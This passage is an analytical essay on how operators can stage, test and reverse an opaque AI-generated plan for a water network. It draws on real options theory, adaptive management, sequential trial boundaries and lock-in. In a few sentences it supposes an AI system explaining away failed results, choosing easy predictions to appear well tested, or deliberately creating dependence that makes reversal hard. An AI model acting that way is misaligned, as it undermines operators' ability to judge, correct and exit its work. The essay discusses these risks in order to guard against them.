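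Suppose the readings fall outside the range, and the AI system replies that an unrecorded pipe explains the difference and the plan needs only a small correction. Failure is much harder to prove here than in an ordinary project, where managers can at least argue about whether an excuse is reasonable, because the engineers may not know enough to do so.

This weakens McGrath and colleagues' case for flexible criteria where the plan is opaque. Their captain benefits from being free to change course because a captain can recognize a waterfall. Operators who can't interpret a surprise gain less from that freedom and are easier to talk into continuing. They have more reason than an ordinary company to stop when they said they would, although they will abandon some sound plans that needed only a small repair. If they want to pursue the AI system's correction, they can treat it as a new plan with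 its own first stage and predictions, so that the correction is tested rather than used to explain away the last result.

### What delay costs

The water example treats the review as instant. Suppose instead that the review causes a delay, which reduces the payoff from a sound plan by *d* because the benefits arrive later and the old pipes keep deteriorating. With a review that is right 80% of the time, the utility finishes a sound plan in 40% of cases, so the plan's expected value falls from 9 to 9 − 0.4*d*. It reaches zero when *d* is 22.5, which lowers the payoff from 160 to 137.5.

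This makes it hard to choose the length of a trial that has to wait for a dry summer. If each year of delay reduces the payoff by 5, the plan breaks even only if a two-year trial is right 73% of the time, or a five-year trial 81% of the time. The five-year trial is about twice as likely to include a dry summer, so it will probably be more accurate, but the engineers should ask whether the added accuracy will make up for the extra three years.

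A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that delay can also close off opportunities. For example, a grant for replacing pipes might expire during the trial. The post argues that waiting is better than acting only if people expect to know more later or expect the action to become more beneficial.

Delay can itself cause irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example, a government that delays climate policy may avoid wasting money on unnecessary controls, but it allows warming that it can't undo. Similarly, a utility whose mains are close to bursting could lose its present network while it studies the new one. Even in theory, irreversibility doesn't always favor caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the usual argument for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognized, but can fail when people are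 very unwilling to trade well-being at one time for well-being at another.

### Odds that nobody knows

The example's other assumption is an even chance that the plan is sound. The engineers can't find this probability by reading the plan, and the value of staging depends heavily on it. The table shows what the plan is worth at different odds if the engineers continue only after a good review.

| Chance that the plan is sound | No review | Review right 70% of the time | Review right 80% of the time | Review always right |
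|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −52 | −14 | −6 | 11 |
| 50% | −20 | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| 70% | 12 | 16 | 24 | 39 |

If a review is right 80% of the time, the utility should start only if the plan has at least a 38% chance of being sound. That means starting at 50% but not at 30%, and few people could say with confidence which of the two is closer for an opaque plan.

At the other extreme, a review can become worthless because the engineers trust the plan too much. If they think the plan has a 90% chance of being sound, an unfavorable result from a review that is right 80% of the time lowers this only to 69%, so they should continue whichever result it gives. Engineers who overestimate the AI system can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still ignore a warning they should have followed.

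The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Adner and Levinthal think that real options are well suited to risk, but that the necessary figures are very hard to supply under Knight's kind of uncertainty. McGrath and colleagues reply that people who know the odds can use conventional methods, and that options reasoning is attractive precisely because it allows for judgment when they don't. But calling the choice in the water example an option doesn't supply the probability that the calculation requires.

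The engineers can still work backward and ask how likely the plan would have to be to work, and how reliable the review would have to be, to justify starting. They might be unable to choose between 40% and 60% but agree that the plan's chances are better than 38%. The AI system's record on similar plans could help, if it has one. Pindyck defends his own models on similar grounds. He concedes that some of their inputs are hard to measure, especially in environmental decisions, but thinks trying a range of values is better than ignoring irreversibility.

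Even a good estimate of the option value may not settle the decision. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than more ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The utility faces a similar question about the 160 it assigned to the finished network. If residents who had thought about living without a reserve would value the network at 130, a plan with a review that is right 80% of the time would lose 3 on average instead of gaining 9.

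## What can a review reveal about a plan nobody can judge?

The utility's decision to start the water plan should depend partly on how often its review would give the right answer. A review can do better than a coin toss only if sound and unsound plans look different by the time the engineers hold it. Inspecting the new valves can't show which kind of plan this is, because the valves will probably work whether or not the plan is sound.

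### How much a clean stage shows

Suppose the AI system divides its plan into more stages, and the engineers start out thinking that the plan is as likely to be unsound as sound. If it is unsound, its flaw has a 5% chance of showing in each stage. A sound plan never shows a flaw. An unsound plan would then get through three stages without trouble 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives:

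P(unsound after three clean stages) = (0.5 × 0.857) ÷ (0.5 × 0.857 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.46

After three successful stages, the engineers' estimate of the probability that the plan is flawed is still close to 50%. If the flaw had a 50% chance of showing in each stage, the same three successes would lower that probability to about 11%. With a 5% chance per stage, the engineers would need 41 successful stages to lower it to the same level.

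| Chance that the flaw shows in each stage | Unsound after 1 clean stage | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 49% | 46% | 37% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

The table assumes that the flaw could show in any stage, which is often too optimistic. Suppose half of all unsound plans have a flaw with a 50% chance of showing in each stage, and the other half have a flaw that can't show until the reservoirs close. Three clean stages then lower the probability that the plan is unsound only to 36%, and it stays above a third however many clean stages come before the closure.

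The engineers can sometimes find out whether a stage tested the plan at all. Suppose they run the new network in one district with its reservoir disconnected. The only possible flaw is that the district will run short in a dry summer, which comes one year in ten, and the probability of that flaw starts at 50%. Someone who knows only that two years passed without a shortage should lower it to 45%. Someone who also checks the rainfall should leave it at 50% if both summers were wet, and can rule out the flaw if either was dry.

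Bad results need the same care, because sound plans can also produce them. If leaks increase under half of unsound plans and a fifth of sound ones, an increase raises the probability that the plan is unsound from 50% to 71%. If leaks increase equally often under both, perhaps because contractors always disturb old joints, the engineers should ignore the increase when judging the plan, though they should still fix the leaks.

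### Treating an action as a test

Ecologists have worked on a similar problem for about fifty years. People who manage rivers, forests and fisheries often can't predict what a change will do, but must act anyway. In adaptive management, which C. S. Holling and Carl Walters set out in books published in 1978 and 1986, managers treat each action as a test of rival predictions.

The managers first agree on what they want and list their possible actions, including doing nothing. They then work with scientists to build several models of the system, each with a different explanation of what is going wrong. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, describes white sturgeon in the Kootenai River, which failed to produce enough young after engineers built the Libby Dam. The dam might have harmed them by reducing summer flows, reducing nutrients, or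 destroying backwaters. Walters and a colleague worked out when each cause would have taken effect. The loss of backwaters should have caused the failure many years sooner, and the reduction in nutrients several years later. Only the reduced summer flows fitted the timing, so managers could avoid spending money on fertilizer that probably wouldn't have helped the sturgeon.

Past data rarely show clearly which explanation is right. Lake trout collapsed in the Great Lakes while both fishing and the number of sea lampreys, which prey on trout, were rising fast. A model that attributes the collapse mainly to fishing and one that attributes it mainly to lampreys can fit that history equally well, yet predict different results from killing the lampreys.

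The managers therefore write down what each model predicts an action will do, take the action, and monitor the results. They then give more weight to the models that predicted well, change what they do accordingly, and repeat the process. With the sturgeon, for instance, they could release more water in some summers than in others and count the young fish.

Adaptive management can be passive or active. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, prefer a definition in which managers try to improve the system in both forms, but in the active form they also choose actions partly to learn from the results. On the Columbia River, agencies increased spring flows to help young salmon reach the sea, which cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Hatcheries, habitats and ocean conditions were changing at the same time, so nobody could tell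 what effect the extra water had. Walters would have alternated high flows with ordinary ones, which would have separated the effect of the water from the other changes and cost less. But Westgate and colleagues don't think the active form is always better. If more information would hardly improve managers' decisions, they can take the action that looks best and watch what happens.

In a passive trial of the water plan, the engineers would switch one district to the new routes and keep measuring. In an active trial, they might switch the district back and forth between the old and new routes every month, if the valves allow it, so they don't mistake a change in the weather for an effect of the plan.

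### Finding rivals for a model nobody can read

The engineers have no model of their own for the new network. At most they have the AI system's model, which they can't follow. Someone with only one model can check whether its predictions come true but can't say which other models would have made the same predictions.

Understanding may matter less than this suggests. Melis, Walters and Korman (2015), in *Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon*, point out that the founders of adaptive management wanted to learn how to manage a system better, whether or not anyone came to understand it. They saw each policy as a treatment to be tried and judged by its results, as doctors did with aspirin.

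On that view, the simplest rival is that the plan makes no difference. To test it, the engineers need an estimate of what would have happened without the plan, which they can get from a similar district on the old mains. They can think of other rivals without learning more hydraulics. If the trial district does well only because the best crew runs it, its results should get worse when an ordinary crew takes over. If it is drawing water from its neighbors, their pressure should fall.

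The engineers could also ask a second AI system to assume that the plan will fail and to forecast the meter readings that would follow. Models are poor at judging proposals on paper, but the engineers wouldn't need to trust the second system's argument, because they could see from the meters which system's forecast was closer. This fails if both systems make the same mistake, since their forecasts would then agree.

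Melis and colleagues concede that the founders' position may have been too extreme. Comparing policies without understanding them usually gives weak evidence, because managers' other obligations interfere with the test, the data are noisy, and the test seldom has enough repetitions or untreated sites. They recommend combining such comparisons with whatever understanding of the system people can get.

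A trial in one district may also miss benefits that appear only at full scale. Walters met this problem on the Fraser River in British Columbia, where he and a colleague proposed reducing fishing across the river to see whether sockeye salmon would recover. Government biologists suggested a cheaper test at one or a few spawning sites. Walters thought this would mislead them, because salmon might return to abandoned sites only when the whole population was large enough to spread. Pink salmon had recovered in a similar way. A landslide had almost eliminated them from the upper river early in the twentieth century, a few thousand reappeared in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning.

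### How often managers have done it

In the twenty years before 1997, Walters took part in 25 attempts to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large experiments, of which only two had adequate controls and repetition. In two other cases, nobody could find a practical experiment. The rest disappeared without result or got stuck in endless modeling.

Walters blamed the belief that a detailed enough model could replace a field test, the cost and risk of experiments, and opposition from officials and researchers with interests to protect. People who cared about nature also disagreed among themselves. In the Florida Everglades, restoring natural flooding could threaten a rare bird that had done well under the artificial conditions. These are one practitioner's explanations, but they aren't specific to salmon or birds. A utility could easily spend years improving a computer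 model of its pipes to avoid the objections a trial would raise.

Westgate and colleagues searched the ecological literature up to 2011 and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management. Only 61 claimed to carry it out, and these described 54 separate projects. Twenty-seven of the projects reported quantitative results, and just 13 compared those results with an underlying model. These counts don't show that the other attempts failed, because many articles only discussed the idea, 58 others described projects that were just starting, and managers don't always publish what they do. One of the best examples, the management of American waterfowl, had been running for 25 years and compared the performance of several models over time.

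*Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, a later review of 65 papers on wildlife by Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, counted the obstacles managers met. Of those with empirical support, 73% lay in the management process itself, such as vague goals, short budgets, staff turnover and poor monitoring. Laws and institutions accounted for 14%, and the ecosystem for 13%. The count measures how often papers mentioned each obstacle, not how much damage it did. Still, it suggests that a utility's trial is more likely to fail for ordinary administrative reasons than because the network is too complicated. An AI system could supply models cheaply, but the utility would still have to agree on its goals and pay for the meters.

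### The floods at Glen Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam, which has controlled the Colorado River above the Grand Canyon since 1963, shows what it can take to learn from a system even when scientists have models and money. The program that studies the river below the dam cost about $10 million a year, according to *Monitoring and Research of the Colorado River Ecosystem* (Schmidt, 2014).

The dam traps sand and holds back the floods that used to pile it into beaches. The river below the dam now gets less than 5% of its former sand supply, mostly from tributaries. In 1995, federal planners proposed limiting the daily swings in the dam's releases. They expected sand from the tributaries to build up on the riverbed over several years, so that an occasional artificial flood could lift it onto the banks.

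The government ran such floods in March 1996, November 2004 and March 2008 (Melis 2011, *Effects of Three High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River Ecosystem*). Scientists also measured what happened to the sand, and in 2002 Rubin, Topping and colleagues reported that the prediction was wrong (*Recent sediment studies refute Glen Canyon Dam hypothesis*). The river usually carried new sand away within weeks or months, so there was little left to save for a later flood.

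The failure was useful because the scientists knew which assumption had produced the prediction. They proposed holding future floods soon after a tributary delivered sand, and the government adopted a similar rule in 2012. If the scientists had measured only the beaches, they might have concluded that floods don't work.

*The state of the Colorado River ecosystem in Grand Canyon* (Lovich and Melis, 2007) reviewed the first ten years of monitoring and found that only about half of the planners' predictions had been correct. Spring floods turned out to help rainbow trout, which may harm the humpback chub, an endangered native fish. Two experiments with steady flows, meant to help young chub, had no measurable benefit.

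The chub recovered anyway, but it is still hard to tell why. Drought lowered the reservoir, so from 2003 the dam released warmer water. Trout became scarce at about the same time. Managers were removing them, but the decline had begun before the removals. Warmth, fewer trout or both could have helped the chub. To find out, scientists would need to observe a warm river with many trout. Melis and colleagues listed that combination as still missing, and concluded in 2015 that managers had not yet got an unambiguous answer from any of the large experiments.

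More recent evidence on the floods is encouraging but incomplete. *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management* (Topping, Grams and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary assessment, reports that operators held floods after four of the five occasions between 2012 and 2016 when there was enough sand. The floods generally built up sandbars faster than ordinary flows wore them down. Between 2017 and 2025 operators held only two floods, despite five such occasions, and the sandbars generally shrank. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the periods may have differed in other ways, such as how much water the dam released in ordinary months. Topping and colleagues say the missing floods have hampered learning.

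Officials skipped releases from Glen Canyon Dam for reasons that had little to do with sand. *Federal Water Tap, November 17, 2025* (Walton, 2025) reports that the government canceled one planned for fall 2025 because of a federal shutdown. *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* (Walton, 2026) reports that the administration decided the following year against releases for the canyon's ecology and recreation, although conditions had met the scientific thresholds. A budget cut or an election could likewise end a utility's trial, leaving the utility with half the data it planned to have at the checkpoint.

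The scientists at Glen Canyon track both the sandbars and the supply of sand in the river. Topping and colleagues compare the supply to a bank account and the sandbars to spending. A flood can build good sandbars by using up the supply, so someone who looked only at the sandbars would approve of a policy that couldn't last. When a trial district does well, the water engineers should likewise check that it isn't slowly draining a shared source.

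### Why looking more often can mislead

Doctors comparing two treatments have a good reason to look at the results before the trial ends, because they shouldn't keep giving patients a treatment that is clearly worse. But the more often they look, the more likely they are to mistake a chance difference for a real one.

The engineers would have the same problem. Suppose the plan makes no difference, and every week for 20 weeks they record which district lost more water, the trial district or a similar one on the old mains. Each week is then like a coin toss. If they check the results only at the end, and abandon the plan if the trial district did worse in at least 14 weeks, they have about a 6% chance of abandoning it through bad luck.

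Now suppose they look every five weeks and stop after any similarly striking result, which means 5 bad weeks out of 5, 8 out of 10, 11 out of 15 or 14 out of 20. Each look has at most a 6% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one across all four is about 11%. The chance would be higher if every review used only new data. Five independent reviews, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one 23% of the time.

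Statisticians correct for this with group-sequential boundaries. Before the trial starts, they set a threshold for each look at the data so that the overall chance of a false conclusion stays at a chosen level. A Pocock boundary uses the same strict threshold each time. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely strict early on and relaxes to nearly the usual threshold by the end.

In a rough version of the second kind, the engineers would stop only if bad weeks outnumber good ones by at least eight. They couldn't stop at week 5, and later they would need 9 bad weeks out of 10, 12 out of 15 or 14 out of 20. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 6%, almost the same as if they had looked only once.

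The disadvantage of stricter rules is that they react more slowly to a bad plan. If the trial district truly does worse in four weeks out of five, the looser rule would stop the trial by week 10 about 70% of the time, compared with 38% for the stricter one. Both would stop it by week 20 more than 90% of the time. If another ten weeks could do lasting damage, the engineers might reasonably accept more false alarms.

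By the same calculation, if engineers reversed the looser thresholds and approved the plan as soon as the trial district looked clearly better, they would approve a useless plan about 11% of the time.

Bayes' rule doesn't require this correction, because the probability it gives depends on the results, not on how often anyone checked them. But to use it, the engineers have to estimate how likely each result would be under a sound plan and under an unsound one, and with an opaque plan they would mostly be guessing. To set a boundary that limits false alarms, they only need to know how much the readings vary by chance.

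### Asking for predictions in advance

If the AI system has to make measurable predictions before each stage, nobody can decide afterward that whatever happened was part of the plan. For example, an early loss of pressure would count against the plan unless the system had predicted it.

A prediction that comes true is stronger evidence that a plan is sound if it was unlikely to come true otherwise. If the plan again has an even chance of being unsound, a fall of a third in leakage at night, which is a bold prediction, would be better evidence for it than the new valves holding their pressure, which is an easy one.

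| Prediction | Comes true if the plan is sound | Comes true if it is unsound | Unsound, after it comes true | Unsound, after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valves hold pressure | 90% | 80% | 47% | 67% |
| Night leakage falls by a third | 90% | 20% | 18% | 89% |

The engineers learn almost nothing when the easy prediction comes true, but its failure would be a real warning. They learn from the bold prediction whether or not it comes true. If a long list of easy predictions comes true, the plan may look well tested without having been seriously tested, and an AI system might choose easy predictions to create that impression.

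The engineers may not know which predictions are bold. They could ask colleagues who haven't seen the AI system's forecast to predict the same readings with their usual methods, assuming the plan has no effect. If the colleagues predict the same numbers, a correct forecast is no evidence for the plan. If the colleagues expect something quite different and the AI system is right, the engineers should take the plan more seriously, even though they still can't explain it.

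Melis and colleagues go further and argue that people learn the most from a model when its predictions fail. They describe a model that has predicted correctly as lucky so far, because several others would probably have made the same predictions, and some of those may disagree with it about the next action. This seems too pessimistic about bold predictions, which can rule out many of the alternatives. But it applies strongly to the water plan, because the first stage changes valves and the second removes the reserve. Correct pressure forecasts with the reservoirs connected don't show that the AI system can forecast how the network will behave without them, since nobody has yet observed the network in that condition.

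A failed prediction is easier to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the plan is bad. The meter may be broken, the crew may have installed a valve backward, or the AI system may be wrong about something that doesn't affect the final result. Scientists at Glen Canyon could use a failed prediction to improve the floods, but the water engineers couldn't use one to improve a plan they don't understand.

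One response is to avoid judging a treatment on a single result. Melis and colleagues suggest trying each treatment two or three times, and dropping it only if neither of the first two results is positive. They also suggest working out how often such a rule would drop a treatment that works or keep one that doesn't. If a good treatment succeeds 70% of the time, the rule would drop it in 9% of cases. If a useless treatment appears to succeed 30% of the time, the rule would keep it in 51% of cases. Managers who worry more about keeping bad treatments than dropping good ones would need a stricter rule.

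Unlike a flood, the sale of the utility's reservoirs can't be repeated. For such cases, Walters recommends finding a reversible action that resembles the irreversible one. On the Hudson River, environmental groups wanted power plants to spend up to $1 billion on cooling towers to protect young fish. Walters suggested that the plants first shut down for refueling at the same time, to show how the fish did without the intakes running. The water utility could keep its reservoirs full but disconnect them for several weeks each summer, with someone ready to reconnect them. It could ask the AI system to predict what would happen each time, and compare those predictions with meter readings before selling any land.

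## When do early steps commit the operators to later ones?

The utility can reconnect a reservoir after a summer's trial, but undoing other parts of the plan would cost money. In the earlier example, the utility could stop at no cost between the $10 million first stage and the $90 million second stage. Suppose instead that stopping has an exit cost of *x* million dollars.

### Two thresholds

With a review that is right 80% of the time, the staged plan was worth 9. Half of all reviews are bad, and the utility now pays *x* each time it stops after one:

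Value = 9 − *x*/2

The plan is worth starting only if the exit cost is below 18.

A second threshold applies once the utility has started. After a bad review, the plan still has a 20% chance of being sound, and finishing it would lose 58 on average. The engineers should stop if stopping costs less than 58. If it costs more, they should finish the plan even though they expect to lose money on it. This is lock-in, where earlier steps have made continuing the better choice even after bad news. The review then can't change what the engineers do, so the plan is again worth −20.

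| Exit cost | Value of the plan before it starts | Best choice after a bad review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Stop |
| 10 | 4 | Stop |
| 18 | 0 | Stop |
| 40 | −11 | Stop |
| 58 | −20 | Either |
| 80 | −20 | Finish |

A utility with an exit cost of 40 should not start. If it has already started, perhaps because nobody asked what reinstalling the old software would cost, it should still hold the review. From that point, the utility would lose 10 on average by finishing regardless, but only 1 by following the review.

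A more accurate review raises both thresholds. If the review is right 90% of the time, the plan is worth starting when the exit cost is at most 34, and the engineers should stop after a bad review if the exit cost is below 74.

Lock-in can also happen when stopping is free. Suppose the bad news comes after the utility has spent 60 of the second stage's 90. Finishing costs another 30, and a 20% chance of receiving 160 is worth 32, so the engineers should finish. This reasoning avoids the sunk-cost fallacy because it counts only what they still have to pay. A contractor who wants the job to continue after each review therefore has a reason to ask for most of the money early.

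If finishing an unsound plan would also do damage worth 90, the engineers should be willing to accept a loss of up to 130 to abandon the plan after a bad review, instead of up to 58. Lock-in is therefore less likely when a plan is dangerous, provided that the people deciding take the danger into account.

### Being stuck halfway

The exit cost is the price of the cheapest way out, which may be to leave the work half done. Suppose the utility can restore its old valves and software for 25. It could instead keep the new equipment on the old routes, but the software runs the pipes badly there and would waste 4 a year for the ten years until the next replacement, or 40 in total, ignoring interest. The engineers would therefore restore the old equipment, and the exit cost would be 25. If contractors had scrapped the old valves and restoration would cost 70, the engineers would keep the half-finished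 network, and the exit cost would be 40.

The plan should not have started in either case, by a small margin in the first and a large one in the second. The cases differ only in what the contractors did with some used valves. Murphy and colleagues modeled a similar problem, on a much larger scale, in partly freed economies.

### Two Dutch railways

An organization can also lose its alternatives, sometimes before it has built anything. In a study included in *Cost Overruns in Large-Scale Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, 2011), Cantarelli and three colleagues examined two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute and the HSL-South, for four signs of lock-in: money or time already spent, a need to justify earlier decisions, growing commitment, and the closing off of alternatives.

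The Betuweroute is a freight line of about 160 kilometers from the port of Rotterdam toward Germany. A 1990 national transport plan included it as the answer to a shortage of rail capacity. From then on, officials mostly studied how to build the line and never fully considered expanding transport on inland waterways. Proposals to use existing track more intensively or to share a connection with Antwerp either weren't taken seriously or came too late. The Dutch economic planning bureau later found that the existing east–west route had more capacity than expected, so the government could have built the line in phases, but the decision-makers ignored this finding.

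The formal decision to build came in 1996, but Cantarelli puts the real decision in 1992, when the government began a planning procedure that made it practically impossible to reopen the question. The official estimate was €2.8 billion in 1992 and €4.1 billion in 1996, and the final cost was €4.7 billion. The overrun was 13% measured from the formal decision and 65% measured from the real one. For the HSL-South, a high-speed passenger line, the overruns were 110% and 404%.

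The government also planned on private financing for the Betuweroute, and some political parties had treated this as a condition of their support. By the time private financing proved impossible, the project had gone too far to abandon. The condition was sensible, but the parties had no way to check whether it would be met while they could still reject the project.

The study covers only two projects, which the researchers chose partly because they were large and well documented, so it doesn't show how common this is. Dating the real decision also takes judgment. Cantarelli says that nobody could withdraw from the Betuweroute after 1992, but also that withdrawal was still possible before construction began, which suggests that politics prevented withdrawal more than engineering did. Some choices also stayed open. The Dutch left room to decide later whether the freight line would cross one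 canal by bridge or tunnel, and planners of the high-speed line added a stop at Antwerp.

Cantarelli also defines lock-in differently, as overcommitment to an inefficient project. The Dutch might well have saved money by stopping in 1992, so by the arithmetic above, the railways may not have been locked in. But they do show that a government can stop developing its alternatives years before it lays any track. The water utility could do the same by dropping its own program for repairing the old mains as soon as the AI system's plan arrives. If the plan then got a bad review two years later, the engineers would have nothing else ready to build. Keeping the repair program up to date would cost money, but it is probably one of the cheaper ways to keep the exit cost down.

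### Increasing returns

Sometimes each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive, which economists call increasing returns. The political scientist Paul Pierson uses this idea to define path dependence in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Under his definition, a process is path dependent if each step makes it harder to switch to an alternative that was once plausible. Others apply the term to almost any case where history matters.

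Pierson illustrates this with an urn, drawing on the economist W. Brian Arthur. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same color.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw is two-thirds. After a second red, it is three-quarters. The chance of drawing three reds in a row is therefore ½ × ⅔ × ¾, or one in four, compared with one in eight for a fair coin. Two reds and a black can come in three orders, each with a probability of 1/12, for a total of one in four. By symmetry, the chance of one red and two blacks is also one in four, as is the chance of three blacks. Mailler (2023) explains in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* that every possible split is equally likely after any number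 of draws.

Early draws matter far more than late ones. A red ball on the first draw raises the share of red from 50% to 67%, while a red ball on the hundredth draw changes it by less than one percentage point. After one red, red has a 75% chance of being the majority in the long run, and after three reds in a row the chance is 94%.

In this simple urn, the colors can settle at any proportion. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a wider class in which the chance of drawing a color needn't equal its share. Suppose the odds of drawing red are the square of the ratio of red balls to black. With two reds and one black, the chance of another red is now four-fifths, and with three reds and one black it is nine-tenths. The first three draws would all be red 36% of the time. Eventually, one color would take over completely.

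*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) had also shown how a similar process could arise from sensible choices. In its model, two kinds of buyers choose between technologies A and B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose one kind of buyer values A at 10 and B at 14, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. If A gets five adopters ahead, even these buyers choose A. The other kind already prefers A, so nobody buys B again.

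At that point, B's makers could win back the next buyer with a subsidy slightly above 1. After twenty more adopters, they would need a subsidy above 21. Arthur found that the technology that wins may not be the better one in the long run, and that small subsidies stop working once a market is locked in.

The same would happen to the water utility if it replaced its valves district by district. Pierson, following Arthur, lists four sources of increasing returns, and each has a counterpart here. The utility pays to set up the new control center only once, however many districts the center serves. Its crews get better at installing the new valves. Neighboring districts work better together if they use the same equipment. *Path Dependence* gives the similar example of a railway, which benefits from using the same track gauge as its connecting lines. And suppliers who expect the new valves to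 become standard will stop making parts for the old ones, which makes that outcome more likely. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that such expectations can make lock-in worse even when they are rational.

Early steps can commit the operators to later ones whether or not the plan is sound. Once ten districts have the new valves, those valves could be the obvious choice for the eleventh just because the first ten use them, and the engineers might mistake that for evidence that the AI system was right.

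One reason to doubt this comparison is that the buyers in Arthur's model think only about their own purchase, while a utility can look ahead. *History Matters*, an article on the urn model, notes that the model leaves out strategic behavior such as pricing to gain market share. Pierson discusses a critique by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who argue that investors who can profit from the better option in the long run will usually back it through a bad start. They also argue that if nobody could have known at the time which option was better, it makes little sense to call the result inefficient.

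Pierson replies that this works poorly in politics, where officials have short time horizons, competition is weak, and rules protect existing arrangements. That describes many public utilities fairly well. With an opaque plan, the more basic difficulty is that farsighted investors help only if they can tell which option is better in the long run, and nobody can. The utility can still foresee increasing returns without understanding the plan, because it is familiar with training, spare parts and compatible equipment. It could keep one crew trained on the old valves and ask a supplier to keep making parts for them until after the review.

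### People who want the next stage

Early steps also change who wants the later ones. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) studied how formerly communist countries should order their reforms when neither the government nor the public knows how they will turn out. They compared introducing all reforms at once with introducing them gradually, and concluded that gradual reforms may be easier to start and that a government should order its reforms so that the early ones create support for the later ones.

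Suppose a town has ten districts with one vote each. If the first stage works, six districts gain 5 each from steadier pressure. The second stage leaves every district 2 worse off, so nobody would vote for it by itself. But the half-finished network can't last, so after the first stage the town must either finish or go back, and going back puts every district back where it started. If the first stage has worked, six districts come out 3 ahead by finishing, and they outvote the four that lose 2. If it hasn't worked, nobody has gained anything, so all ten districts vote to go back.

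The same sequence therefore lets the town back out if a step fails, and produces a majority for finishing the plan if it succeeds. This also helps explain why a gradual plan can be easier to start. People risk less by trying a first step they can still reverse, even if they suspect that its success would lead them further than they now want to go.

A majority may also vote to finish a bad plan, though. In the example, finishing gains the town 10 in total. If the second stage cost each district 4 instead of 2, the six districts would still come out 1 ahead and vote to finish, but the town as a whole would lose 10. The six are voting based on their own water pressure, which is little evidence of whether the rerouting will work in a drought. If the first stage provides benefits whether or not the plan is sound, such as new jobs or lower bills paid for by borrowing, it could produce a majority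 for finishing whatever the review finds.

Private investment can have a similar effect. Dewatripont and Roland found that gradual reform may lead people to invest sooner, because they have less to gain by waiting than when everything changes at once. In another version of the paper, they add that this investment may make the reforms harder to reverse. If the utility's cautious start encourages developers to build homes on high ground, where the new valves deliver enough pressure, the utility can no longer go back without leaving those homes short of water.

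The engineers could allow for this by counting support only from people who don't gain from the next stage. They could also delay connecting new customers until after the review. Waiting would give up some early benefits, and with them some of the support that made the plan possible, so a utility that is confident in its review may reasonably choose not to wait.

### Depending on the planner to get out

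An opaque plan has a source of lock-in that an ordinary reform usually lacks. If nobody understands how the changed network works, the engineers may need the AI system's help to undo their changes.

The old valves are easy to reinstall, but the control software is harder to reverse. Suppose it adjusted thousands of settings during the first stage to suit the new valves, and restoring the old settings would now burst a main in some places and leave a hospital short of water in others. The engineers can ask the AI system for a safe order in which to reverse the changes, but they couldn't evaluate that plan either.

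The engineers would also need to ask the AI system how to go back just when they had most reason to doubt it. A bad review is evidence that the system has misunderstood the network, and if it has, its instructions for going back may rest on the same misunderstanding.

Suppose abandoning the plan costs 10 if the reversal instructions work and 100 if they don't, because the utility then has to rebuild the controls by hand. The engineers find out whether the instructions work before they have to choose between abandoning the plan and finishing it. If the instructions always work, the plan is worth 4 at the start. If they fail a quarter of the time, the engineers will sometimes finish a plan they no longer believe in, because finishing loses 58 and abandoning it would lose 100. The average cost of a bad review, beyond the money already spent, then rises from 10 to 22, and the plan is worth −2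 at the start, so the utility should refuse it.

This assumes that the AI system is still available and can at least guide the engineers to the end. If its developer withdraws the model, raises the price or changes how it behaves, the engineers might be unable to finish the plan or go back. A replacement system could help, but it would have to work with a network that another system designed for reasons nobody recorded. An AI system might even create this dependence on purpose, but one that is honestly trying to run the network well can create it just as easily.

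The utility can find out how much it depends on the AI system by rehearsing a reversal. Before the first stage, it can ask for written reversal instructions and save the old settings. After changing one small district, it can have a crew restore that district without further help from the system. This shows the engineers how hard it is to undo the changes, even if they don't understand the plan, and a failed attempt would affect only one district. A small district might be easier to restore than a whole town, so they should repeat the rehearsal as the changes spread.

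### Control comes early and knowledge comes late

Several of these obstacles to turning back grow as the work proceeds. Crews forget how to use the old equipment, suppliers stop selling it, customers build around the new network, and the software's settings move further from any that people recognize. Stopping is easiest early on, when the engineers know least about the plan. By the time they have learned enough to want to stop, it may be too difficult. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who made the argument about new technologies in general.

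For a single review the dilemma becomes a question of timing. The table gives three possible dates, with everything else as before.

| Date of the review | Review is right | Exit cost | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 2 | −8 |
| Middle | 80% | 10 | 4 |
| Late | 90% | 40 | −3 |

The plan is worth starting only if the review happens on the middle date. An early review is too unreliable, and by the time of a late one, leaving is too expensive. With other figures, there might be no date that works. If the middle review were right only 70% of the time, the plan would be worth −4, and the utility should refuse it whichever date it could choose.

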